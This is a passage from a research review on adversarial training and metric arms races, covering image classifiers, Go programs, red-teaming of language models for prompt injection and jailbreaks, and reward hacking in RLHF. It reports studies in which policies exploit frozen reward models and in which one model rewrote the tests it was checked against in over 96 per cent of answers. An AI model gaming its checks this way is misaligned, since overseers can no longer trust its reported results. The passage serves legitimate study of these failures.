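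One check used altered training images that had fooled the network at epoch 60 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Without a cut in the learning rate, the network still labelled fewer than 25 per cent of these images correctly from epoch 150 onwards. After a cut, it labelled most of them correctly, but its robust accuracy on test images fell.

This check also provides evidence about cycling. In the linear game, an old alteration fools the classifier in one round and helps it in the next. If the deep network had been cycling in a similar way over many epochs, its accuracy on the old images should have risen and fallen. Its accuracy stayed low, which is evidence against slow cycles, although the check could have missed faster ones. A level robust accuracy does not prove that the players are at an equilibrium, since different networks can have the same accuracy.

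Smaller steps bring the linear classifier closer to equilibrium, but in deep networks they trigger robust overfitting. The two results are compatible because the deep network's game uses only the training images. Better play in that game can reduce robustness on unseen images, which is the true goal.

Robust overfitting also depends on attack strength. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that on CIFAR-10 it is mild with a budget of 2/255 and more severe with larger budgets up to 8/255. Wang and colleagues found that it peaks at around 10/255 and then weakens. They propose restoring the balance between attacker and classifier by strengthening the attacker or limiting the classifier after the learning-rate cut. Their combined method showed little or no robust overfitting even after 500 epochs.

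*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) tracked test images that lost their robustness during training. The network still classified the unaltered images correctly, but they had become easier to push across the boundary between classes.

### Catastrophic overfitting

PGD is slow because it needs several gradient calculations for every batch. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each pixel by the full budget in a single step. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that training against FGSM can work almost as well as training against PGD, but that small changes to the attack can make the training fail. They tested each CIFAR-10 classifier against a strong PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

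| Attack used in training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the image itself | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues used the name catastrophic overfitting for the failure in which a classifier still resists the single-step attack but loses all its robustness to stronger ones. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) points out that the classifier has overfitted to the single-step attack, not to the training images. Its loss around each image has changed so that one gradient step no longer finds a harmful alteration, but several smaller steps still do.

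Accuracy against the training attack is a measure of the true goal, which is robustness to all allowed alterations. The classifier optimizes this accuracy, which then no longer indicates robustness. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares this to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern in its input.

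Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, tracked the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 44 to 11 per cent, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73 to 80 per cent. Accuracy against a three-step attack was also misleading, rising to 86 per cent.

Pan moved the parameters in a straight line from a robust average of past parameters to the collapsed ones. About three quarters of the robustness disappeared along the way, but the training loss stayed within 7.5 per cent of its usual level. Gradient steps on this loss are therefore unlikely to make the network robust again.

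The averaged model's robustness stayed at 44 to 46 per cent throughout the collapse. Averaging also helps in GANs, but the benefit here may not come from opposite errors in a cycle cancelling out. The weight of old parameters in the average is multiplied by 0.9995 at each step, so the last 100 batches make up only about 5 per cent of it, and it would have lagged behind any sudden change. In 4 of 11 other runs that collapsed, the averaged model collapsed too, 6 to 24 epochs later. In the other 7 it never did, so delay may not be the whole explanation.

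Pan turned this into a safeguard that resets the network's weights to their average whenever robust accuracy on held-out images drops sharply. He combined it with a single-step method that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on altered and unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, half the runs collapsed without the safeguard and none did with it. The reset did not work for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts along with the network.

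### Collapse and recovery

The behavior closest to cycling in these experiments occurs over a few batches. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (Li, Jana and colleagues, 2020) compared two 30-epoch runs with random starts. When measured once per epoch, one run seemed to avoid catastrophic overfitting and the other collapsed near the end. Measurements every ten batches showed that the seemingly successful run had also collapsed but had recovered almost immediately.

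Li and colleagues suggest that a random start sometimes lets the single-step attack find harmful alterations again, which forces the classifier to relearn its robustness. But in 25 longer runs, every classifier had collapsed by epoch 70. They then removed the random starts and switched to PGD for a few batches whenever robust accuracy on held-out images dropped. The classifier collapsed and recovered several times and ended up robust.

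These repeated swings differ from the loop in the linear game, where each refit removes one weakness and creates the opposite one, so the attacker always has a successful reply. In these experiments, the training attack stops working, and the network recovers only when a lucky start or a stronger attack exposes the weakness again. In the runs with PGD, a rule set by the researchers triggered each recovery, so those runs don't show that the two players would keep cycling without it.

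## Experiments with attackers and defenders trained together

Attacks on image classifiers usually start from scratch on each image, so there is no earlier attacker to test against later defenders. When the attacker is a model that learns, researchers can save copies of both models during training (checkpoints) and test every attacker against every defender. The defender corresponds to the measure designer, and the attacker to the optimizer. If both make progress, each attacker beats all earlier defenders and each defender beats all earlier attackers. If they cycle, an old attack eventually works again on a new defender.

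### How long a tournament has to be

Alternating best responses in the checking game produce the grid below. Each attack is the best response to the same-numbered defender, and the next defender is the best response to that attack.

| | Attack 1 (games B) | Attack 2 (games A) | Attack 3 (games B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender 1 (checks A) | Works | Fails | Works |
| Defender 2 (checks B) | Fails | Works | Fails |
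| Defender 3 (checks A) | Works | Fails | Works |

Attack 1 fails against defender 2 and works again against defender 3, so three defenders are enough to expose the cycle.

The cycle takes longer to appear when there are more loopholes. Suppose there are k + 1 loopholes, and the defender starts with no protection and can cover only the k that attackers used most recently. The first k revisions only add protection, so every defender beats all earlier attacks and every attack beats all earlier defenders. At revision k + 1 the defender has to drop its oldest protection, and the first attack works again. A tournament with k or fewer revisions would therefore give the same results as steady progress.

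Gradual learners can create the same illusion. Suppose the players circle the equilibrium of xy at distance r, with the attacker's lean at x = r cos θ and the defender's at y = r sin θ. When an attacker saved at angle s meets a defender saved at angle t, the defender's payoff is

r² cos s sin t.

While both angles are between zero and a quarter turn, this payoff rises with t against every attacker and falls with s against every defender. Later checkpoints therefore do better than earlier ones on both sides, although neither player is getting closer to equilibrium. For the attackers alone, this apparent progress can last half a turn.

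The training curve shows roughly how far around the cycle the players have gone. During training s equals t, so the defender's payoff is ½r² sin 2θ, and attack success dips twice per turn. With payoff xy, a tournament that spans two dips will always include some defenders against which later attackers do worse.

### Skill and cycles

Most contests mix skill with cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that any symmetric zero-sum game splits into a transitive part, where the difference between two agents' ratings decides the match, and a cyclic part, where each agent's wins and losses average out to zero.

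Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and A beats C 60 per cent of the time. An agent's margin is its chance of winning minus one half, so the margins in these three pairings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Each agent's rating is its average margin against all three agents, including a margin of 0 against itself. This gives 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C.

| Match | Margin | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
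|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| B against C | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C against A | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.3 |

The last column is rock-paper-scissors. A list of winners would not reveal it, because A beats both of the others.

The theorem applies only when both players choose from the same set of agents, which attackers and defenders don't. One way round this is to pair each attacker with a defender and have two pairs play each other in both roles. In the checking game, a pair with leans (u, v) then scores uv′ − u′v against a pair with leans (u′, v′). This is the payoff of the disc game, Balduzzi and colleagues' standard example of a purely cyclic game, so skill plays no part in the checking game.

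In self-play, each new agent trains to beat the previous one. In a transitive game, an agent that beats its predecessor also beats all earlier agents. In the disc game, the best response to any agent is a quarter turn away, so self-play with full best responses returns to its starting point after four steps.

Balduzzi and colleagues recommend training against a population instead. One of their methods computes a Nash equilibrium among the agents found so far, trains a new agent against that mixture, and adds it to the population. They tested this on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and whoever wins more areas wins. The population did much better than the final self-play agent. But a population of all the agents that self-play had produced did slightly better than this method. Much of the trouble with self-play on Blotto came from throwing away the old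 agents, as one would expect from the theory of time averages.

A population can help only if better strategies exist. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that in games people enjoy, strategies of middling skill form many cycles, while the strongest and weakest form few. For each of several games, they generated about 1,000 agents from search programs of different strengths, including some that tried to lose, and found this pattern. Artificial games such as Blotto and the disc game did not have it.

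The cycles in the middle can be enormous. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their construction, each strategy's early moves identify it, and the two players then win or lose on purpose according to a fixed list. Nobody would play like this, but the proof shows how large cycles can be among strategies that aren't designed to win.

They then tested how large a population has to be to avoid cycling. Starting with the weakest agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in all the real games. Above a critical size, almost all converged to the strongest agent. In the disc game, no population size stopped the cycling. If a population covers all the styles at one level of skill, an agent that beats every member has to come from a higher level, but the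 disc game has no higher level.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) repeated the population test with data from real chess games. It suggests that strong non-transitivity may be one reason players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700. The population size needed for convergence did not always match the size of the largest cyclic group, so the theory gives only a rough guide to how many old opponents to keep.

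### Hardening a Go program

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary that won 97 per cent of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo easily beats amateurs, the three form a cycle. This is compatible with the spinning-top picture, whose top is perfect play, because a program can be far above human level on average and still far from perfect against an unusual opponent.

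The adversary exploits KataGo's poor judgement of ring-shaped groups of stones. Researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the ring, not because of any cycling between strategies.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put KataGo through nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the defender played 18 per cent of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The attacker then trained against a frozen copy of the new defender. Afterwards, the researchers played all the attackers against all the defenders.

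The grid showed no cycling. With at least a modest amount of search per move, each defender usually beat the attacker it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Attackers also beat the defenders from earlier rounds. But the tournament may have been too short to show cycling because, as Tseng and colleagues explain, the defender's training data still included games from every previous round. In the earlier model, nine revisions cannot reveal a cycle if k is nine or more.

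The final defender was still vulnerable. The ninth attacker won 42 per cent of games against it even when it examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers also trained a new attacker that had never played against the intermediate defenders, using less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender. This attacker won 81 per cent of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096, so the defender's training had made attacks harder.

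A tournament tests whether old attacks come back, while training a new attacker against a fixed defender gives a lower bound on how much an opponent could gain, as Farnia and Ozdaglar's freezing test does for GANs. The Go defenders passed the tournament test but failed the test with a new attacker.

Nearly all the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Human players find the differences subtle and the new versions no harder to stop, but the defenders did not generalize from one version to the next.

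KataGo's developer went through a similar contest outside the laboratory. In December 2022, he began to start a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings, and added more positions as people found new attacks. The researchers kept training new attackers:

| KataGo network | New attacker's win rate | Positions KataGo examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the defence | 97% | 4,096 |
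| May 2023 | 47% | 4,096 |
| December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |

*Beyond the Board*, an account by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the December 2023 attacker won only 27 per cent of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows don't measure a trend precisely, but they show that 18 months of patches had not fixed the weakness.

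Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that plays only against its equal may never explore such positions. They had ruled out one other explanation, the type of neural network, by training a Go program with a different type. That program still lost 78 per cent of games to a ring attack.

### OpenAI's GPT-Red

The largest experiment with language models is *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own products. The researchers trained an attacker to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that a model reads, such as a web page. The attacker earned a reward when an attack succeeded, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing their original task. The final run used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for reinforcement learning on a production model.

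In smaller controlled runs, attack success dipped repeatedly as the attacker found a strategy, the defender learned to resist it, and the attacker moved on to another. This pattern alone could describe the four-move loop of the checking game, but when the researchers played checkpoints against each other on one task, later attackers were almost uniformly better against all the defenders, old and new. The defenders' resistance to held-out attacks also rose fairly steadily.

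If the tournament covered several dips, it rules out a simple cycle like the one on xy, because later attackers in such a cycle would have done worse against some defenders. The results fit real progress better than a short cycle, but a cycle through dozens of strategies could also produce many dips before the first strategy became useful again.

Wallace and colleagues also compared different kinds of opponent. An attacker trained against a fixed defender became good at beating that defender but worse against others. Even when both players learned, an attacker facing a single defender often settled on a few strategies. Training against many defenders kept its strategies more varied. In one run with nine defenders, the attacks that worked on one did not always work on the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for each defender's weaknesses. This run shows that a population preserves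 variety, but it can't show whether a population prevents cycling, because all nine defenders were frozen.

OpenAI then used the attacker's output to train GPT-5.6. In a held-out exercise, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4 per cent of attempts, and its success rate had fallen with each new model. But GPT-Red had trained against models only up to GPT-5.5, so the exercise resembles testing a Go defender against the previous round's attacker. The Go defenders won more than 95 per cent of such games and then lost to the next attacker. Testing whether GPT-5.6 is different would require training a new attacker against it.

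### Defenders that could refuse everything

A language model can resist every harmful request by refusing all requests. This would end the arms race at an equilibrium nobody wants, so researchers now penalize refusals.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Self-RedTeam, which first appeared in June 2025 and uses one model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites both harmful and harmless requests. The defender loses points for giving a harmful answer or for refusing a harmless request, and the attacker gains whatever the defender loses.

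They prove that at a Nash equilibrium of a simplified version, the defender's answer to every prompt is safe. A defender that always refuses is guaranteed a score of zero, so the game's value to the defender is at least zero. If some prompt led the equilibrium defender to score below zero, the attacker would gain by switching to that prompt, so the pair would not be at an equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the reward model judges safety correctly and does not show that training reaches an equilibrium.

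The defender started out weak and steadily improved while attack success fell. But the published curves average three runs, which can hide cycles that occur at different times in each run. Attacks were also more varied when both roles learned, with no tactic exceeding 30 per cent, than when only the attacker learned and 86 per cent of its attacks used the same tactic.

Later tests suggest that the defender had not reached the theorem's equilibrium. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), which trains the attacker and defender as separate models, tested both methods against three established attacks that adapt to their target.

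| Defender | Success of first attack | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% |
| Separate models | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% |

The researchers were comparing their own method with a rival's, but even their defender still failed in up to a quarter of cases.

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft updated the attacker and defender in alternating phases, usually of ten steps each. The defender earned one reward for resisting harmful requests and another for answering harmless ones helpfully. If half the requests are harmless, a defender that refuses everything earns at most half the available reward. The defender's helpfulness stayed high throughout training.

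Both players' rewards fluctuated at first and levelled off after about 500 steps, but the attacker had also narrowed to a few ways of framing its requests. The apparent convergence may have happened because the attacker stopped exploring, not because it had run out of successful attacks. Jailbreaks from one collection, which differed in style from the defender's training attacks, still succeeded 24 to 26 per cent of the time.

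If neither model had prior training in its role, the defender dominated, because resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues therefore trained the attacker alone first. They also compared the usual ten-step phases with switching after every step, in three 300-step runs each. Attack success on the main benchmark was 4.9 per cent with the longer phases and 6.0 per cent with the shorter ones, a difference well within the variation between runs. These runs ended before the point where rewards had levelled off in the longer run.

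### Why long cycles remain possible

Unlike the designer in the checking game, a large neural network may be able to resist many attacks at once, so it would not need to forget old ones. If it can cover every loophole, one defender is best against all attackers and the contest can settle. Broad training tasks and populations of past opponents both favour such a defender, which probably explains much of the steady progress in these experiments.

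There are signs of a limit, however. When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one, attack success against the defender fell from 8.1 to 4.7 per cent on the main benchmark. But on one set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the defender's answer rate also fell, from 95.6 to 88.8 per cent. If extra protection keeps reducing helpfulness, developers will at some point want to relax an old protection that no current attacker tests, and doing so would reopen a loophole.

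An archive of past opponents can prevent cycling as long as the defender keeps training on it. *CoER* (2026) trains defenders against prompt injection with such an archive. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) uses a similar method in Core War, a game in which small programs fight inside a simulated computer. It has a language model write each new program to beat a growing list of earlier ones. With an archive, k grows with the number of rounds, so the cycle in the earlier model never closes, but each round has more old opponents to train against.

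No experiment described here ran long enough to show what happens when old attacks drop out of training. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), for example, followed a single line of eight generations in each set-up, and recommends that future defenders face historical attacks. A stronger test would remove the oldest attacks from the training data, continue training for many more rounds, and then bring those attacks back.

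## Experiments with reward models retrained against a policy

The attackers in the last section earned rewards for making a defender fail. A language model in ordinary preference training has no such task, but it often ends up exploiting its reward model's mistakes.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's comparisons of answers, and the language model, called the policy, learns to write answers that the reward model scores higher. Overoptimization begins when the score keeps rising while answer quality falls. Developers can then collect comparisons of the new answers and retrain the reward model, which starts another round of a metric arms race.

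### How a policy comes to exploit a frozen reward model

During training, the policy usually maximizes

(average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the starting model).

At the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its probability under the starting model times exp(R/β), where R is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Each extra point of score therefore multiplies an answer's odds by exp(1/β), which is larger when the penalty is weaker.

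Suppose the starting model gives three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong about the rarest.

| Answer | Share at the start | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 10% | 1 | 1 |
| Confident nonsense | 0.1% | −1 | 2 |

The mistake is easy to make because only about two of 2,000 answers from the starting model would be nonsense. Its effect depends on how hard the policy optimizes.

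| Factor exp(1/β) | Share of nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no training) | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 48% | 1.44 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 91% | 1.91 | −0.82 |

Light training is worthwhile here because it mostly promotes good answers. But the ratio of nonsense to good answers is the factor divided by 100, so nonsense outnumbers good answers once the factor exceeds 100. A rarer exploit would need a larger factor to overtake good answers, but it would still do so eventually. A designer who could see true quality would stop training near its peak, but no one can locate that peak from the score alone.

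If the designer retrains the reward model on the last policy's answers, 91 per cent of the new data is nonsense and the mistake soon disappears. But less than 0.1 per cent of that data is ordinary answers, so a reward model trained on it alone could be as wrong about them as the first was about nonsense. A designer who throws away old data can therefore replace one mistake with another, as in the checking game.

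### Four rounds with a simulated judge

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) asked whether repeated retraining removes overoptimization, postpones it or leads to a recurring cycle of new forms of it. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, the gold model, chose the better answer in each comparison in place of human judges, and its score served as the true goal. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it optimized had 70 million, or 160 million in some runs.

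Each round began with comparisons of the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model, always from the same starting point, and trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one set-up, and varied three design choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Preference data | Latest round only; all rounds pooled; a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
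| Reward | Latest reward model; mean score of all so far; lowest score of all so far; one model with averaged parameters |
| Starting policy | The original model; the last round's policy; a point between earlier policies |

They measured the gold score after the policy had adapted to the newest reward model. This avoids overrating the new reward model, as would happen in the checking game, where every new check looks perfect until the optimizer responds.

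The best combination was to pool all the data, use the latest reward model and restart from the original policy. In the first round, the gold score turned negative once the policy's KL divergence from the original model passed about 200 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive past that point with all three data options. Pooling helped most clearly between 50 and 200 nats.

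The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed over the rounds, but the gains shrank after the third round and some overoptimization remained in every set-up. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores and found a mismatch that the averages had partly hidden. In every round, this mismatch grew again once the policy had moved far from the answers in the training data.

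With restarts, results improved from round to round, so these runs show no sign of cycling. But four rounds contain only three revisions, too few to reveal a cycle through more than three loopholes.

### Pooling data and averaging reward models

By the fourth round, the pooled reward model had trained on 4,000 comparisons and the others on 1,000, so it had more data as well as older data. The reward model trained on a fixed-size sample, which included old answers without adding data, did only slightly better than the one trained on the latest data alone. If forgetting old exploits had been the main problem, the sample should have recovered much of pooling's advantage. Most of that advantage therefore probably came from the amount of data, which is also how Wolf and colleagues explain it.

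The mean-score option is close to drawing an old measure at random for each case, which is the strategy that follows from the theory of time averages. With the smaller reward models, it was not significantly better than using the latest one. Averaging the reward models' parameters gave similar results.

But the theorem guarantees little in this setting. Even in the checking game, the bound for multiplicative weights after four steps allows a duality gap of 1.18 out of a maximum of 2. The theorem also assumes the designer has low regret, but each of these reward models was completely refit to the latest answers, which is closer to best response. The old reward models also had to score answers unlike any they had trained on, the same weakness that Metz and colleagues suspected in their old discriminators.

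Pooling the data resembles fictitious play, because the designer responds to everything the optimizer has done so far. In the checking game, a designer who follows that rule keeps switching between checks forever. Here the designer can settle, because the gold model never changes. A reward model that matched the gold model on every answer would be the best measure against any policy, and more data brings the designer closer to such a model.

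Averaging old reward models, by contrast, preserves some of their mistakes. In the example with three kinds of answer, suppose the first reward model scores nonsense at 2 and the second correctly scores it at −1. The mean is 0.5, so nonsense still scores higher than an ordinary answer. A reward model trained on both rounds' data can score nonsense at −1.

The lowest-score option would also give nonsense a score of −1. Under this option, the policy has to satisfy all the reward models at once, as if facing a designer with the resources to run every check. But if even one reward model wrongly gives good answers low scores, those answers end up with low final scores. When Wolf and colleagues used the larger reward models, the mean-score and lowest-score options improved the most, and by the fourth round both came close to pooling. Combining old measures may therefore work better when each is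 already fairly accurate.

### Policies that could not recover

Some policies continued training from where the previous round had ended. They overoptimized in the first two rounds, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that used the same kind of data but restarted from the original model improved in every round. The policies that failed to recover used fixed-size samples, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have recovered with pooled data.

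One cause was that long training had left these policies producing less varied answers, and reinforcement learning can strengthen only the answers that a policy still produces. In the example, heavy training cuts the share of ordinary answers from 89.9 to 0.08 per cent, so even a corrected reward model would rarely have one to reward.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, which set the network's parameters at the start of each round to

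new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × previous end.

The average result improved steadily, but runs that had strongly overoptimized still did not recover. If quality stays low after a revision, the designer therefore cannot conclude that the new measure has failed, because the policy may be stuck even though the measure is better.

Restarting the policy avoids this problem but discards anything useful it had learned. It also makes the contest less like GDA, in which both players continue from their current positions, because only the designer carries anything over from earlier rounds.

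### Retraining the measure during a run

Collecting human comparisons slows each round of retraining. Researchers can train a discriminator without new human judgements by labelling reference text as real and the policy's text as generated. They can therefore retrain it every few steps, as in image GANs.

Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* to train UserLM-2.0, a language model that plays the human side of a conversation with an AI assistant. Developers use such simulators to test assistants, so the simulator has to cover everything in its task description and still sound like a real user. Part of its reward came from a discriminator that classified the user's messages as written by a person or not.

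Gul and colleagues retrained the discriminator every 25 steps during a 156-step training run. Half of its data came from the latest 25 steps and half from everything before them. In early runs with a frozen discriminator, the simulator had maximized its naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing fewer, much longer messages.

They tested the finished simulators with three detectors and counted a conversation as natural if it fooled at least one. The strictest was a new discriminator trained specifically to recognize the simulator being tested.

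| Conversations from | Average probability of being real, by the specialized detector | Share that pass as natural |
|---|---|---|
| The model before reinforcement learning | 25.3% | 68.2% |
| Training without a naturalness reward | 6.6% | 42.0% |
| Training with a frozen discriminator | 0.8% | 11.3% |
| Training with a retrained discriminator | 9.4% | 71.8% |
| Real people | 96.4% | 100% |

Training the simulator against a frozen discriminator gave worse results than training it with no naturalness reward. The resulting simulator was about as easy to detect as GPT-5.6 Sol prompted to act as a user, which passed 10.2 per cent of the time.

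Retraining prevented this collapse but added little naturalness. The pass rate rose by less than four points, and the specialized detector identified the final simulator more easily than the original. The main gain was in staying on task. The share of conversations that were both natural and faithful to the task rose from 27.8 to 46.2 per cent.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar contrast in smaller models trained to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its answers alone. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a discriminator learns to score GPT-5-Chat's answer above the smaller model's answer to the same prompt, and the smaller model's reward is the score its own answer receives. When the discriminator was frozen, the smaller model began to exploit it after about 300 steps, and its answers grew to as many as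 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator was continuously retrained, Chi and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking in the whole run.

Chi and colleagues also asked people to compare the answers. In almost every comparison, the models trained with GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30 per cent of the time, against both the original models and models fine-tuned directly on GPT-5-Chat's answers. However, they chose which saved version to test partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so these results do not rule out drift in other versions. The record of answer length during training is better evidence that retraining kept length stable.

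The discriminator also needed initial training. When Chi and colleagues skipped it, the score of a 7-billion-parameter model on their main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 it reached with ordinary fine-tuning.

### A reward model anchored to a rule

In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer. *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that on one test set, 96 per cent of the answers such a checker accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63 per cent of all correct answers, rejecting many because of their format. A reward model is more flexible but easier to exploit.

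The Cooper method trains the policy with the reward model and uses the checker to keep retraining the reward model. At each step, it takes an answer that the checker accepts and has another language model rewrite it to reach a wrong result. The reward model then learns to score the original above the altered copy.

With a frozen reward model, the reward of one policy jumped to nearly 1.0 around step 120, while its accuracy on a standard set of problems fell from 58 to below 52 per cent. Under Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving. A second model, Llama-3.2-1B, gave these averages over five sets of problems:

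| Reward used in training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 38.5% |
| Frozen reward model | 24.8% |
| Rule-based checker alone | 42.2% |
| Cooper | 42.7% |

Cooper was only half a point better than the checker alone, so access to a reliable rule probably explains most of its success. The reward model also never trained on the policy's own wrong answers. Its wrong examples were altered copies of correct answers, so its training did not depend on finding each new exploit. Its accuracy on a separate test stayed at about 89.7 per cent throughout training.

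This makes Cooper a weak test of the minimax model, where the designer responds directly to the optimizer's latest move. The comparisons with frozen measures are limited too, because a cycle requires both players to move. When retraining beats a frozen measure, it shows that retraining prevents a simple kind of exploitation. We have to look at how the retrained runs behaved over time to learn whether two moving players settle.

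### Replay and swings in length

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, report more of this behaviour. Their method, VARL, combines an automatic check with a discriminator trained on example answers:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × (discriminator's probability that it is an example answer).

One of their tasks was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. It had to return two files, its solution and an unchanged copy of the tests. The automatic check ran the solution on the returned tests, so the model could cheat by rewriting them.

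When Damani and colleagues used the automatic check alone, the model cheated in more than 96 per cent of its answers, with or without a KL penalty. With VARL, the rate was 1 per cent, and true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 per cent. Cheating rose briefly around step 30, then quickly fell. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to use it to identify the model's answers. This single rise and fall was not a cycle, because the old exploit did not return.

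Damani and colleagues took several precautions against cycling. They trained the discriminator on equal parts recent answers and answers sampled at random from the whole run, a technique called replay. They also updated it only when its accuracy on the latest answers was below 80 per cent, so that it would not get too far ahead of the policy. Because VARL combines these precautions, its low rate of cheating does not show how much replay contributed.

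The clearest oscillation came from a story-writing task. When the discriminator received the full stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. This looks like the overshooting in the Dirac-GAN, with story length in place of position.

The swings stopped being a serious problem when another model condensed each story into a description of its plot, style and tone, and the discriminator received only that description. The set-ups apparently differed only in the discriminator's input, so replay was probably also in use when the swings were serious.

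Replay, which trains the discriminator on stored older stories as well as recent ones, might not prevent cycling. Suppose human stories average 500 words and the discriminator can only favour longer or shorter stories. The policy's recent stories have come down to 500 words, but the stored ones average 600. An even mixture averages 550, so the discriminator still favours shorter stories and pushes the policy below 500 words. Recent stories have to fall to 400 words before the mixture matches the human average. For a discriminator this simple, a longer memory makes the overshoot worse.

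Trained on the same mixture, a more flexible discriminator could learn that very long and very short stories are both unusual. Replay therefore helps most when the measure can cover several failures at once, which the designer in the checking game cannot do. The effect of replay also depends on the proportions of old and new data. In UserLM-2.0's retraining at step 150, each of the latest 25 steps supplied about 2 per cent of the discriminator's data, while each earlier step supplied at most 0.4 per cent, so old conversations stayed in the data but had much less influence.

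Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, tried to reduce oscillation by controlling when the discriminator learns. Their policy plays chords to accompany a live melody. After a warm-up, they updated the discriminator only when the policy's average realism reward passed a threshold, which corresponds to a probability of about 63 per cent that its chords came from real music. Otherwise they left the discriminator unchanged so that the policy could catch up.

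On the objective xy, slowing one player by a constant factor does not stop the cycling, so the benefit of waiting may come from keeping the reward informative. A discriminator that confidently rejects everything gives the policy little indication of which change would help.

### Optimistic steps for a process reward model

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, took their remedy directly from game theory. A process reward model judges each step of a solution, not just the final answer. They trained theirs against a generator that takes a correct step and introduces an error the reward model might miss. The generator serves only to provide hard examples, and the reward model later guides a separate language model.

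The generator earns 1 for an error the reward model misses, 0 for one it catches, and −1 if the step is still correct. The reward model earns 1 for a correct judgement and loses 1 for a wrong one. The sum of the two payoffs varies, so the game is not zero-sum.

Juneja and colleagues switched between the players every five updates, added penalties to both players' payoffs, and replaced ordinary gradient steps with optimistic GDA. They trained the reward model half on correct steps and half on errors from current and past generators. They then removed two of these features and measured how well a 20-billion-parameter language model solved mathematics problems with the reward model's help.

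| Version of the training | Accuracy on the MATH problems |
|---|---|
| Full method | 91.0% |
| Without the entropy bonus, which rewards varied play | 86.4% |
| Without optimistic steps | 84.6% |
| Without either | 83.6% |

Both features helped, and their benefits overlapped. But final accuracy does not show whether the versions without them were cycling or were worse for another reason.

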